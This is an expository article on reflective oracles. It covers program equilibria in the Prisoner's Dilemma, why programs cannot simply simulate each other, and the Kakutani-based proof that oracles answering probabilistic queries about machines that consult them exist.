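# Reflective oracles and the equilibria of agents that query each other's behavior

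## Games between programs, and why a program cannot simply run its opponent

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what computer programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced it to give game theory a foundation in which the players are ordinary programs that are part of the world. Players who use the oracle to predict each other, and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, play a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both defect. In an older line of work, by contrast, programs read each other's source code and cooperate, and much of what makes reflective oracles interesting is working out why the results differ.

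### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its one equilibrium

An ordinary game consists of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff (or utility) for each player that depends on what everyone does. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. We call this the base game to distinguish it from the games between programs below.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each either cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a homely version: two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping his own space closed while the other's is open. The payoffs here will always be these, with the row player's first:

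| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One way to read the numbers is that each player starts with 1 and can cooperate by giving up 1 so that the other player gets 2.

Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, which in this game comes down to a single number, the probability of cooperating. Suppose a player cooperates with probability x, the other player cooperates with probability y, and the two randomize independently. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives an expected payoff of

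2xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 + 2y − x.

In words: 1, plus twice the other's probability of cooperating, minus one's own.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and possibly mixed, each of which is a best reply to the others. Here a player controls only x, which has a minus sign in the formula, so the best reply is x = 0 whatever y is. The equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect, which gives them 1 each. Mutual cooperation would give them 2 each, but it is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and get 3.

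Suppose instead that the two probabilities always had to be equal, so that y = x. The payoff would then be 1 + x, and cooperation would raise it. This is roughly the argument that Rapoport made in the 1960s for cooperating even in a single play: two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so the real choice is between 2 each and 1 each. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues quote Howard's version, which uses the same two numbers, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They add that Hofstadter called such reasoning "superrationality", and that decision theorists dispute his claim that similar minds are enough to justify it. Both sides can accept the payoff formula, but they disagree about whether y stays fixed when x changes.

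From here on, a program that outputs 1 cooperates and a program that outputs 0 defects. Some of the sources number the actions the other way round, so readers will need to check which convention a source uses before comparing formulas.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other players' programs as input. The program's output is its player's action in the base game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which players choose programs rather than choosing directly between cooperating and defecting.

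What makes this more than a roundabout way of choosing an action is a fact that Tennenholtz traces to von Neumann: a program is a set of instructions, and it is also a file, which programs can read and compare with other files. So a player can submit the following program. If the other player's program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect. (A program can get hold of its own text for the comparison. Programmers call the trick quining, and a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that it always works.)

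If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. With y = 0, the deviator gets 1 − x, which is at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation in a game played once. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces games of this kind back to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988). According to Barasz and colleagues, both had already described the copy-recognizing program.

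Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games, a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some strategies in the base game produce it and each player receives at least their minimax value. A player's minimax value is the most they can secure when the others try to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation, mutual defection and unequal payoffs such as 2.5 for one player and 1 for the other.

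The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that program equilibria can reproduce any Nash equilibrium of the base game, but some lead to actions that are not a Nash equilibrium of that game. Mutual cooperation between two copy-recognizing programs is an example.

### Running the opponent

The copy-recognizing program is brittle because it only compares its opponent's text with its own and does not predict what the opponent will do. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld tells Filan that an extra space is enough to break the scheme. So is a difference in phrasing, as when one player writes "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs then defect against each other, even though the players had the same intentions.

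The obvious repair is for a program to judge its opponent by behavior, running the opponent's code to see whether it cooperates and responding in kind, but this fails when both programs do it. It works against an opponent that ignores its input and always cooperates or always defects, because the run ends and the program can copy the result. If programs A and B both use this method, however, A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and so on. Each level waits for an answer from the level below, and there is no lowest level, so neither program ever outputs anything, however fast the computer.

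A program game needs a rule for programs that never halt, and papers on program games handle this differently. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and when they ask whether a player could gain by switching programs, they consider only switches after which every program still halts. Such rules make the definitions workable, but they don't give A a way to find out what B will do.

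In this example, two programs that each copy the other could consistently both cooperate or both defect, and a cleverer method of prediction might settle on one of these outcomes. In a different game, however, prediction can fail regardless of the method used.

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, that each has the other's source code, and that each somehow predicts the other's choice correctly. Because the programs are deterministic, the game must end in one of four combinations of heads and tails. But in every combination one player loses, and that player, having foreseen the other's choice, would have won by choosing the other side of the coin. The two players therefore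 cannot both predict correctly and both respond sensibly, whatever method they use to predict.

Economists already knew a form of this regress that involves no code. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, considers two players of Matching Pennies who are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. To choose, player A needs a probability that B will play heads. But B's choice depends on the probabilities B assigns to A's actions, so A must predict those first, and they depend on what B expects A to expect. A chain of beliefs can support a choice. For example, A plays heads expecting heads from B, who would play heads expecting tails from A, who would play tails expecting tails from B, and so on. But such chains exist for every strategy in the game, and none gives a reason to prefer its strategy to the others. Sugden, who credits the argument in essence to the economist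 Ken Binmore, concludes that common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption in games like this one. The problem differs from that of the deterministic programs of Fallenstein and colleagues, which have no consistent solution, because Sugden's players have too many.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

The theory of computation has a standard account of this sort of failure, based on the Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. For every ordinary program, some Turing machine computes the same thing. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description of it.

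The halting problem is to build a single machine that takes the description of any machine, together with an input, and correctly reports whether that machine would ever halt on that input. No such machine can exist. Suppose one did, and call it H. We could then build a second machine, D, that takes a machine's description and uses H to check whether that machine halts when given its own description. D loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When D runs on its own description, it loops if H reports that it halts and halts if H reports that it loops, so H is wrong in either case. Mathematicians call this kind of proof diagonalization. In a table with all machines listed down the side and their descriptions in the same order along the top, D differs from every listed machine at that machine's diagonal entry, which records whether it halts on its own description.

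The same construction is an obstacle to predicting an action. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that, given a procedure that determines the output of any program, one could write a version of the liar paradox: a program that applies the procedure to itself, then returns 0 if the predicted output is 1, and returns 1 otherwise. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version for machines that flip coins, in which the machine queries whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then outputs whichever the reply ranks as less likely.

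Matching Pennies splits the liar program between two players. The first player outputs whatever the second outputs, and the second outputs the opposite of whatever the first outputs, so the first player's output has to be the opposite of itself.

If no machine can do the predicting, the players might use an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box attached to a Turing machine that correctly answers questions of some fixed kind in one step, even when no machine could compute the answer. A halting oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary opponent by asking whether the opponent's program halts and, if it does, running it to see which action it outputs.

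But the opponent in a fair game has the oracle too, so it is no longer an ordinary Turing machine. As Fallenstein and colleagues note, a halting oracle does not in general allow a player to predict another machine that uses one, because the argument with H and D also applies to machines with the oracle attached. A stronger oracle could cover these machines, but if the players used it, they would again lie outside its range. However strong the oracle, a player can predict opponents that use weaker ones but cannot in general predict those that use the same one, and a game between equals requires each player to predict the other.

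### Binmore's statement of the problem

*Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) stated the difficulty almost thirty years before reflective oracles were introduced. Binmore was writing about the foundations of game theory. He counted at least ten rival notions of equilibrium that were serious contenders for games in which a move can reveal information to the other players.

Binmore objected to theories on which a rational player can cope only with opponents who reason exactly as he does. He compared such a player to the bridge expert who usually loses, then explains that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. He argued that rational behavior should include the ability to exploit bad play, which requires a player to consider other hypotheses about how opponents think. This objection counts against the argument for cooperation that Howard reported, which has no basis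 once the opponent might reason differently. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

To make the question precise, Binmore supposed that the players are Turing machines that exchange Gödel numbers before play begins. A machine's Gödel number is an integer that encodes its full description, so the machines are in effect swapping source code. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponents perfectly. Binmore allowed that a universal Turing machine can do this, but wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

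A spectator with a universal machine can run the players' programs and wait for their outputs, though it cannot tell in advance whether the programs will ever finish. A player that tries this has a further problem, because the outputs it is waiting for may depend on its own.

Classical game theory avoids the problem by allowing mixed strategies, which give Matching Pennies an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues objected that the classical theory treats players as special objects that a description of the game must list one by one, although in the real world a player is no more fundamental than a rock or a cloud. They wanted players who could reason about each other as they reason about the rest of their surroundings, which required an oracle that answers questions about the machines that call it. Diagonalization rules out any such oracle whose answers are always definite and correct,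 but not one that answers some questions at random.

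## What a reflective oracle answers, and what it leaves open

The machines that use the oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues call probabilistic oracle machines, are Turing machines with two extra instructions. They can flip a coin that has any rational probability of landing heads, and they can query the oracle and use its answer to determine their next step. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is the code of such a machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. It represents, roughly, the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle replies 1 for yes or 0 for no, and its reply may be random.

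### The definition

Suppose for now that every machine in a query halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with the oracle O. Then O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query (M, p):

- if P(M = 1) > p, then O answers yes with probability 1;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O answers no with probability 1.

When P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer yes with any probability from 0 to 1. A yes therefore guarantees only that P(M = 1) is at least p, and a no only that it is at most p.

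M may query O about other machines or about itself, so P(M = 1) can depend on O's answers, including its answer to (M, p). The definition is therefore a consistency requirement on all of O's answers at once. It isn't obvious that any oracle meets this requirement, but the next section proves that one does.

Fallenstein and colleagues add that separate calls to the oracle are statistically independent, even when they repeat the same query. If the oracle answers yes to a query half the time, each call is like a new coin flip. A list of probabilities, one for each query, therefore describes the oracle completely.

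When two players share an oracle, it matters that its answers to separate calls are independent. Suppose a player in Matching Pennies chooses heads or tails according to the answer to a single query. If a repeated query always got the same answer, the other player could make the same query, learn the choice and win every time. If the oracle flips a new coin for each call, the other player can learn how likely heads is but not whether the first player chose heads.

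### The liar program

We can now define the liar program from the previous section precisely. Let M query the oracle on (M, 1/2) and output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, then P(M = 1) = 1 − a.

If 1 − a is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer yes with probability 1, so a = 1 and 1 − a = 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − a is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer no with probability 1, so a = 0 and 1 − a = 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore 1 − a = 1/2, and a = 1/2. The oracle can answer this way because it may answer yes with any probability when 1 − a is exactly 1/2. It then answers yes half the time, and M outputs 1 half the time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that every reflective oracle must answer yes to this query with probability 1/2.

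The same argument works for thresholds other than 1/2. If a liar queries the oracle about the threshold 0.7, the oracle answers yes 30% of the time and the liar outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7. The liar's probability of outputting 1 always equals the threshold in its query, which is the only case where the definition lets the oracle randomize its answer.

Repeating the query changes the oracle's answer probabilities but still doesn't make the oracle wrong. Consider a version of the liar that makes the query (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. Because the calls are independent, it outputs 1 with probability (1 − a)², which again has to equal 1/2, so a is about 0.29. (If both calls shared one coin flip, a would be 1/2 as before.)

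If a program repeats the oracle's answer instead of contradicting it, more than one answer can be correct. Let M query (M, 1/2) and output the answer, so that P(M = 1) = a. If the oracle always answers yes, M always outputs 1, and the answer is correct. If it always answers no, M always outputs 0, and that answer is correct too. Answering yes half the time also works. So oracles that satisfy the definition can give different answers about a program like this one. When programs use the oracle to play a game, the outcome can depend on which oracle they use.

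### Why a yes does not prove that a program halts

A reflective oracle can handle the liar, but the natural way of using one to solve the halting problem fails. Given any program T, let N be a program that runs T and outputs 1 if T halts. If T halts, then P(N = 1) = 1, and the oracle is certain to answer yes to the query (N, 1/2). If T never halts, neither does N. The definition above covers only machines that halt with probability 1, so the oracle may then answer yes, no, or either at random.

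A yes therefore doesn't show whether T halts. The oracle cannot answer no when T halts, so a no would prove that T runs forever, but the oracle does not have to answer no even then. Having N output 0 when T never halts would not solve this, because N would first have to determine that T never halts, which is the original problem.

Leike and colleagues prove a general version. No probabilistic machine can take an arbitrary program and, whichever reflective oracle it has, output 1 with probability above one half if the program halts and below one half if it does not. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that one can first fix the free answers about machines that make no queries, in any way, and then extend them to a full reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles therefore answer no to (N, 1/2)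 for every ordinary program T that never halts. Someone with such an oracle could use it to solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but knowing only that an oracle is reflective is not enough to rely on it for this.

No choice of free answers would let the oracle reliably report whether machines that use it loop forever. As Benja Fallenstein notes in the forum post *Multibit reflective oracles*, the diagonal argument from the previous section rules this out. The liar avoids contradiction because a probability of one half lies between its two outputs, but a reliable report on looping has no such middle value.

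### Completing the missing probability

A definition that covers only machines that always halt is awkward to use, because there is no general way to tell which machines those are. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give a stronger pair of conditions, which apply to every machine:

- if P(M = 1) > p, then O answers yes with probability 1;
- if P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then O answers no with probability 1.

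For a machine that always halts with 0 or 1, P(M = 0) is 1 − P(M = 1), so the second condition is the same as before. It differs when the two probabilities add up to less than 1. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle must answer yes at every threshold below 0.3 and no at every threshold above 0.5. From 0.3 to 0.5, its answer is unconstrained. For the program N above, when T never halts, the answer is unconstrained at every threshold from 0 to 1, so the halting test fails under these conditions as well.

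Taken literally, the conditions would let the oracle answer no at 0.35 and yes at 0.45, although no single probability fits both answers. Leike and colleagues allow this, but Wyeth and colleagues require each machine to have a crossover value q between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0), inclusive. The oracle answers yes at every threshold below q and no at every threshold above it, and can give either answer only at q itself. They call this a step reflective oracle and credit the stricter definition to Fallenstein and colleagues. The credit is fair because the 2015 existence proof assigns every machine such a value, although the two conditions stated in that paper also admit the looser kind of oracle.

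With a crossover value q, the oracle treats the machine as if it output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.36 in the example, 0.06 of the missing 0.2 goes to the output 1 and the other 0.14 goes to the output 0. This is called completion, and it doesn't change a machine that always halts, because the lower and upper limits on q are then equal.

For other machines, completion is partly arbitrary. Wyeth and colleagues note that two machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions. A machine that never halts and makes no queries can have any completion, given a suitable oracle. So the completed probability is a convention that the oracle uses consistently in all its answers about that machine, not a fact about what the machine would have done had it finished.

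The stricter definition also extends more easily to machines with more than two possible outputs, which games with more than two actions require. Each output has its own crossover value, and these values must add up to 1. An output not on the list counts as a failure to halt, and the oracle redistributes its probability in the same way.

### How the definition developed

The treatment of machines that never halt changed more than once before the 2015 paper. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, traces the idea through a series of forum posts by Fallenstein. It began in mathematical logic as a kind of truth predicate for pairs of sentences that cannot both be true. The predicate had to give the right answer if either sentence was true, and could answer arbitrarily if neither was. The oracle has the same structure, and its two sentences are "the probability is above p" and "the probability is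 below p". Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the 2015 paper, suggested using Turing machines instead of logic.

In the first version with machines, the oracle gave informative answers only about machines that halt with every oracle, and it had to answer no about all others. This made it a halting oracle for ordinary programs. To test whether an ordinary program T halts, one can query a machine N that runs T and then outputs 1. If T halts, N outputs 1 with every oracle, so the query (N, 0) gets a yes. If T runs forever, the query gets a no. This caused no contradiction because a machine that consults the oracle to decide whether to loop will loop with some oracles and halt with others. The oracle therefore had to answer no about such a machine, whether or not it halted.

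Fallenstein changed this rule because of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that might be generating the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Many of those programs eventually stop producing output, and the old rule required special handling for them. To deal with them, *Multibit reflective oracles* let machines write a stream of bits and added a string of bits to the query. The oracle now answered whether M's output begins with that string with probability greater than p. The paper also introduced completion, which means that if a machine stopped writing, the oracle answered as if it had carried on, filling in the remaining bits from an arbitrary distribution.

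The longer queries soon turned out to be unnecessary. In *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough*, Fallenstein has each machine take the bits so far as input and output only the next one. The probability that a stream begins with 101, for example, is then the product of the probabilities that the first bit is 1, that a 0 follows 1, and that a 1 follows 10. Queries about single bits are enough to find each of these.

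*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses queries made up of a machine T, a history of earlier bits, and a threshold p. For every machine and history there is a crossover value q, which lies between the probability that T outputs 1 and one minus the probability that it outputs 0. The oracle answers yes when p is below q and no when p is above q. When p equals q, it may answer at random, with fresh randomness for each call. This is the step reflective oracle of Wyeth and colleagues restricted to two outputs. The history matters mainly for agents that act repeatedly and learn, such as those that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build with reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. For a game played once, a query needs only the machine and the threshold.

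### Estimating and reproducing a probability

The oracle answers only yes or no, but a program can use these answers to estimate a probability to any precision. It first queries whether the probability is above 1/2, keeps the half of the range that fits the answer, and repeats the query at the midpoint of that half. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.3. The oracle answers no at 0.5, yes at 0.25, no at 0.375, no at 0.3125 and yes at 0.28125. These five answers place the probability between 0.28125 and 0.3125, and each further query halves the interval.

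If one of the thresholds equals the crossover value, the oracle may give either answer. The search still converges, because the value is an endpoint of whichever half the program keeps, and the remaining queries close in on it. But the program can never confirm that it has hit the value exactly. However many queries it makes, it cannot distinguish a probability of 1/2 from one that is very slightly higher or lower.

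As Wyeth and colleagues stress, this search uses only the machine's description and never runs the machine. The oracle therefore avoids the regress that arises when two programs run each other. Two programs can each estimate the other's probability of cooperating to within a hundredth, and both will finish after seven queries.

A program can also reproduce another machine's output probability without being given that probability. It picks a threshold u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above u, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The answer is yes when u is below q, the probability that M outputs 1, or that its completion does if M might not halt. This happens with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with exactly that probability. The oracle can answer either way when u equals q, but the chance of that is zero.

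The program cannot use a uniformly random u as the threshold in a query, because u has infinitely many binary digits and the threshold must be a rational number that the program can write down. Wyeth and colleagues give a procedure that draws the digits of u one at a time while running the halving search for q. After every step, the program has one interval containing u and another containing q. It outputs 1 once the interval for u lies entirely below the interval for q, and 0 once it lies entirely above. Each step roughly halves the chance that the comparison is still undecided, so the program halts with probability 1, usually after a few queries.

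The oracles of Leike and colleagues are looser and may give contradictory answers inside the free range, so the binary search can end at a different point each time. Leike and colleagues take the average of these end points as the machine's completed probability, and the same sampling procedure reproduces it.

A program that uses this method on its opponent is a mirror program. Two mirror programs that face each other both halt.

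### Why a program cannot react with a guaranteed jump

Suppose a player wants to cooperate if the opponent cooperates with probability at least 1/2, and defect otherwise. A simple threshold program asks the oracle whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is above 1/2, and cooperates if the answer is yes. This program does what the player wants when the probability is above or below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the oracle can answer either way, so the program may defect when the player wants to cooperate. If the program uses a slightly lower threshold, such as 0.49, the oracle can answer either way at 0.49 instead, and the program cooperates with opponents between 0.49 and 1/2, against whom the player wants to defect.

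By the liar argument, no program that always halts can follow the sharp rule exactly against every opponent, even by combining many oracle queries. Suppose such a program D exists, using the oracle in any way. Let M be an opponent that runs D on M's own code and outputs the opposite of D's action. If M cooperates with probability at least 1/2, D cooperates for certain, so M defects for certain. If M cooperates with probability below 1/2, D defects for certain, so M cooperates for certain. Both cases are contradictory, so D cannot exist.

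A program can have a guaranteed reaction if it reacts gradually. Instead of fixing its threshold at 0.5, it can draw the threshold uniformly at random between 0.45 and 0.55. It then defects for certain when the opponent's probability of cooperating is below 0.45 and cooperates for certain when it is above 0.55. In between, the program's own probability of cooperating rises linearly, and at 0.5 it is exactly 1/2 with every reflective oracle. An opponent that runs this program and does the opposite now has a consistent probability of cooperating, also 1/2. A narrower band would make the rise steeper but never vertical.

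Programs that respond to each other can drive a probability onto the exact threshold they query, as the liar does at 1/2 and at 0.7. The oracle's answer is unconstrained in those cases, and it determines how the programs behave. If the opponent's probability were fixed in advance by something unrelated to the oracle, we could reasonably expect it almost never to equal the threshold.

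## Why reflective oracles exist, and how hard they are to compute

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, we have to find answers that are still correct after the machines act on them. Such answers form a fixed point, a point that some process maps to itself, and theorems give conditions under which a fixed point must exist.

The liar program, which queries (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer, shows the problem in miniature. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. Write F(a) for the set of answer probabilities that would be correct given this behavior:

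- if a is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so F(a) contains only 1, a certain yes;
- if a is above 1/2, F(a) contains only 0, a certain no;
- if a is exactly 1/2, F(a) contains every number from 0 to 1.

A reflective oracle requires a value a that belongs to the set F(a). The graph of F stays at height 1 until a = 1/2, drops vertically to 0 there, and stays at 0 afterward. The diagonal, where height equals a, has to cross this graph, and it does so halfway down the vertical part.

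### Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

Kakutani's theorem extends this picture to many dimensions. Let K be a set of points, and let F assign to every point x in K a set F(x) of points in K. The theorem says that some x belongs to its own F(x) if three conditions hold:

- K is non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In finitely many dimensions, a compact set is one that has limited extent and includes its boundary.
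- Every F(x) is non-empty, closed (it includes its boundary) and convex.
- The graph of F is closed. If a sequence of points x₁, x₂, … converges to x, and points y₁, y₂, … taken from F(x₁), F(x₂), … converge to y, then y belongs to F(x).

The liar shows why the last two conditions matter. If the oracle had to answer yes at exactly 1/2, F(1/2) would contain only 1. The correct answer is 0 for every a just above 1/2, but 0 would not be in F(1/2), so the graph would not be closed. If the oracle could answer either yes or no at 1/2 but could not randomize, the graph would be closed, but F(1/2) would contain only 0 and 1, so it would not be convex. Neither version has a fixed point. Letting the oracle randomize at 1/2 satisfies both conditions, because F(1/2) is then the whole interval from 0 to 1.

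Brouwer's older theorem covers the simpler case where F(x) is always a single point that varies continuously with x. It would be enough for an oracle that may make small errors, because the oracle's probability of answering yes could rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability passes through a narrow band around p. For an exactly reflective oracle, the probability of answering yes has to jump at p, so we need Kakutani's theorem.

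### The existence proof

A full oracle answers infinitely many queries, so Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan published in 1952. They describe a candidate oracle by two functions:

- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers yes to the query (M, p);
- eval(M) is the probability with which, according to the oracle, M outputs 1.

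A candidate is therefore an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for every query and one for every machine. The entries need not be consistent with one another yet. The set K of all such lists is an infinite-dimensional cube. It is convex, because any weighted average of two lists is another such list, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

Next we need F. Given a candidate (query, eval), F contains every pair (query′, eval′) that obeys certain rules. The rules for the oracle's answers restate the definition of reflectivity:

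- if eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1;
- if eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0;
- if eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1.

The rules for eval′ follow each machine for just one step. The proof counts a machine's code and the current contents of its tapes as a single object, so a machine that has taken one step is simply another machine. The value of eval′(M) depends on what M does next:

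- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin that lands heads with probability r, and becomes N on heads and N′ on tails, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M makes a query to which the candidate answers yes with probability y, and becomes N on yes and N′ on no, then eval′(M) = y·eval(N) + (1 − y)·eval(N′).
- If M halts, eval′(M) is 1 for the output 1 and 0 for the output 0. For any other output it can be anything from 0 to 1.

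The probability that M outputs 1 can jump as the oracle's answer probabilities change, so setting eval′(M) equal to it would leave a gap in the graph of F. For example, a machine might repeat one query until it gets a yes and then output 1. If each answer is yes with any positive probability, however small, the machine eventually gets a yes and outputs 1 with probability 1. If the probability of yes is 0, the machine runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0.

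With the one-step rules, a fixed point only has to satisfy eval(M) = y + (1 − y)·eval(M) for this machine, where y is the probability of yes. When y is above 0, the only solution is eval(M) = 1. When y is 0, the equation becomes eval(M) = eval(M), so any value satisfies it, including 1, and there is no gap. Completion also comes from this, since the equations do not determine the value of a machine that never halts.

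We can now check Kakutani's conditions. Each rule sets one entry of the new pair using only the old pair, so the rules cannot conflict, and F is never empty. Each entry is either fixed at a single number or free to take any value from 0 to 1, so F always gives a closed, convex box, possibly flat in some directions.

To show that F has a closed graph, suppose that a sequence of candidates converges, and that for each candidate we choose a pair (query′, eval′) from its image under F so that the pairs also converge. The rules for eval′ are equations built from sums and products of a few entries, so they still hold in the limit. The rule for query′ also holds in the limit. For example, if p is 0.5 and eval(M) converges to 0.6, then eval(M) is eventually above 0.5, so query′(M, p) is eventually 1 and its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The delicate case is when eval(M) approaches 0.5 from above.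 Then query′(M, p) is 1 all along the sequence, but in the limit eval(M) equals p, where the rule allows any answer, including 1.

This argument uses sequences to test whether the graph is closed, which is not valid in every infinite-dimensional space. In a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles*, which contains an earlier version of the proof, Cole Wyeth notes that this step relies on the space being metrizable. This means that some measure of distance between points gives the same notion of convergence. The space is metrizable because there are only countably many machines and rational thresholds, so we can number the entries, multiply the difference in entry i by 2⁻ⁱ, and add up the results to get a distance. Wyeth calls his point a nitpick, and he and his colleagues include the missing step in their own version of the proof.

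Kakutani's theorem now gives a pair (query, eval) that obeys its own rules. Let O be the oracle that answers yes to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). To show that O is reflective, we prove that for every machine M and every number of steps T,

P(M outputs 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0 within T steps).

For T = 0 the claim is only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. If the claim holds for T steps, it also holds for T + 1, because M's next step turns M into machines with T steps left, and eval(M) is the correctly weighted average of their values. Letting T grow without limit shows that eval(M) lies between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0). eval(M) is the crossover value from the previous section. By the rules for the answers, O answers yes at every threshold below eval(M) and no at every threshold above it, so O is reflective.

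The proof needs only one change for machines with more than two outputs. Wyeth and colleagues let eval(M) be a probability distribution over the possible outputs instead of a single number. Averages of distributions are still distributions, so the one-step rules work as before.

### Fixing some answers in advance

The same proof gives a stronger result, the extension theorem. For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by keeping the rules for queries in R and setting query′(M, p) for all other queries to the probability that O answers yes. Fixing these entries as constants doesn't affect any of Kakutani's conditions. If R contains every query, the theorem reduces to the existence of a reflective oracle.

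Outside R, the new oracle can be wrong, because O may have been wrong there or because its old answers no longer fit what the machines now do. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by choosing a set A of machines that query the oracle only about machines in A, and assuming that O answers all queries about them correctly. They then apply the theorem with R as the set of queries about all other machines. The machines in A get the same answers as before, so they behave as before, and the answers about them remain correct. The theorem ensures that the queries in R are also answered correctly, so the new oracle is reflective on every query. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

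Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but this method yields many. Let M be the program that queries (M, 1/2) and outputs the answer. M queries the oracle only about itself, so each of its three consistent answers (always yes, always no, and yes half the time) extends to a full reflective oracle. For a machine that never halts and makes no queries, any crossover value from 0 to 1 also extends to a full reflective oracle, so there are at least as many reflective oracles as real numbers.

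We can even store information in these free values. Suppose a machine reads a history of bits and then loops forever. For each history, we can choose the probability with which the oracle treats the machine as outputting 1, and these probabilities can match any distribution over infinite sequences of bits. A program with the resulting oracle can recover that distribution to any precision with the halving search. Every such distribution is therefore computable with some reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues note that no single oracle works for all of them, because there are only countably many machines.

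Fallenstein and colleagues use the extension theorem to show that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle.

### Building an oracle from a game

Leike and colleagues describe the fixed-point proof as non-constructive: it shows that an oracle exists but gives no way of finding one. For some small sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that does. It builds an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers. The set R of queries has to be:

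- finite;
- closed, meaning that the machines in R never make a query outside R;
- bounded, meaning that there is a number B such that no machine in R makes more than B calls, whatever answers it gets.

For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players: n main players, nB copy players and nB auxiliary players. Each player has two actions, 1 and 0. In any Nash equilibrium, the probability that a main player chooses 1 is a correct probability of yes for that player's query.

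The main player for the query (M, p) gets a payoff of p for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the player's expected payoff is the probability that M outputs 1. The player's best replies therefore match the conditions for a reflective oracle. The best reply is 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the player is indifferent and can randomize in any way.

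The game includes copy players because M may make several calls, including calls about M itself. If M makes the same query twice, its output probability can contain the square of the answer probability, as it did for the version of the liar that queries twice. One player's single action cannot produce a square, and a player's payoff for choosing 1 cannot depend on how often that player would have chosen 0. So each main player has B copies, which randomize independently and stand in for separate calls to the oracle.

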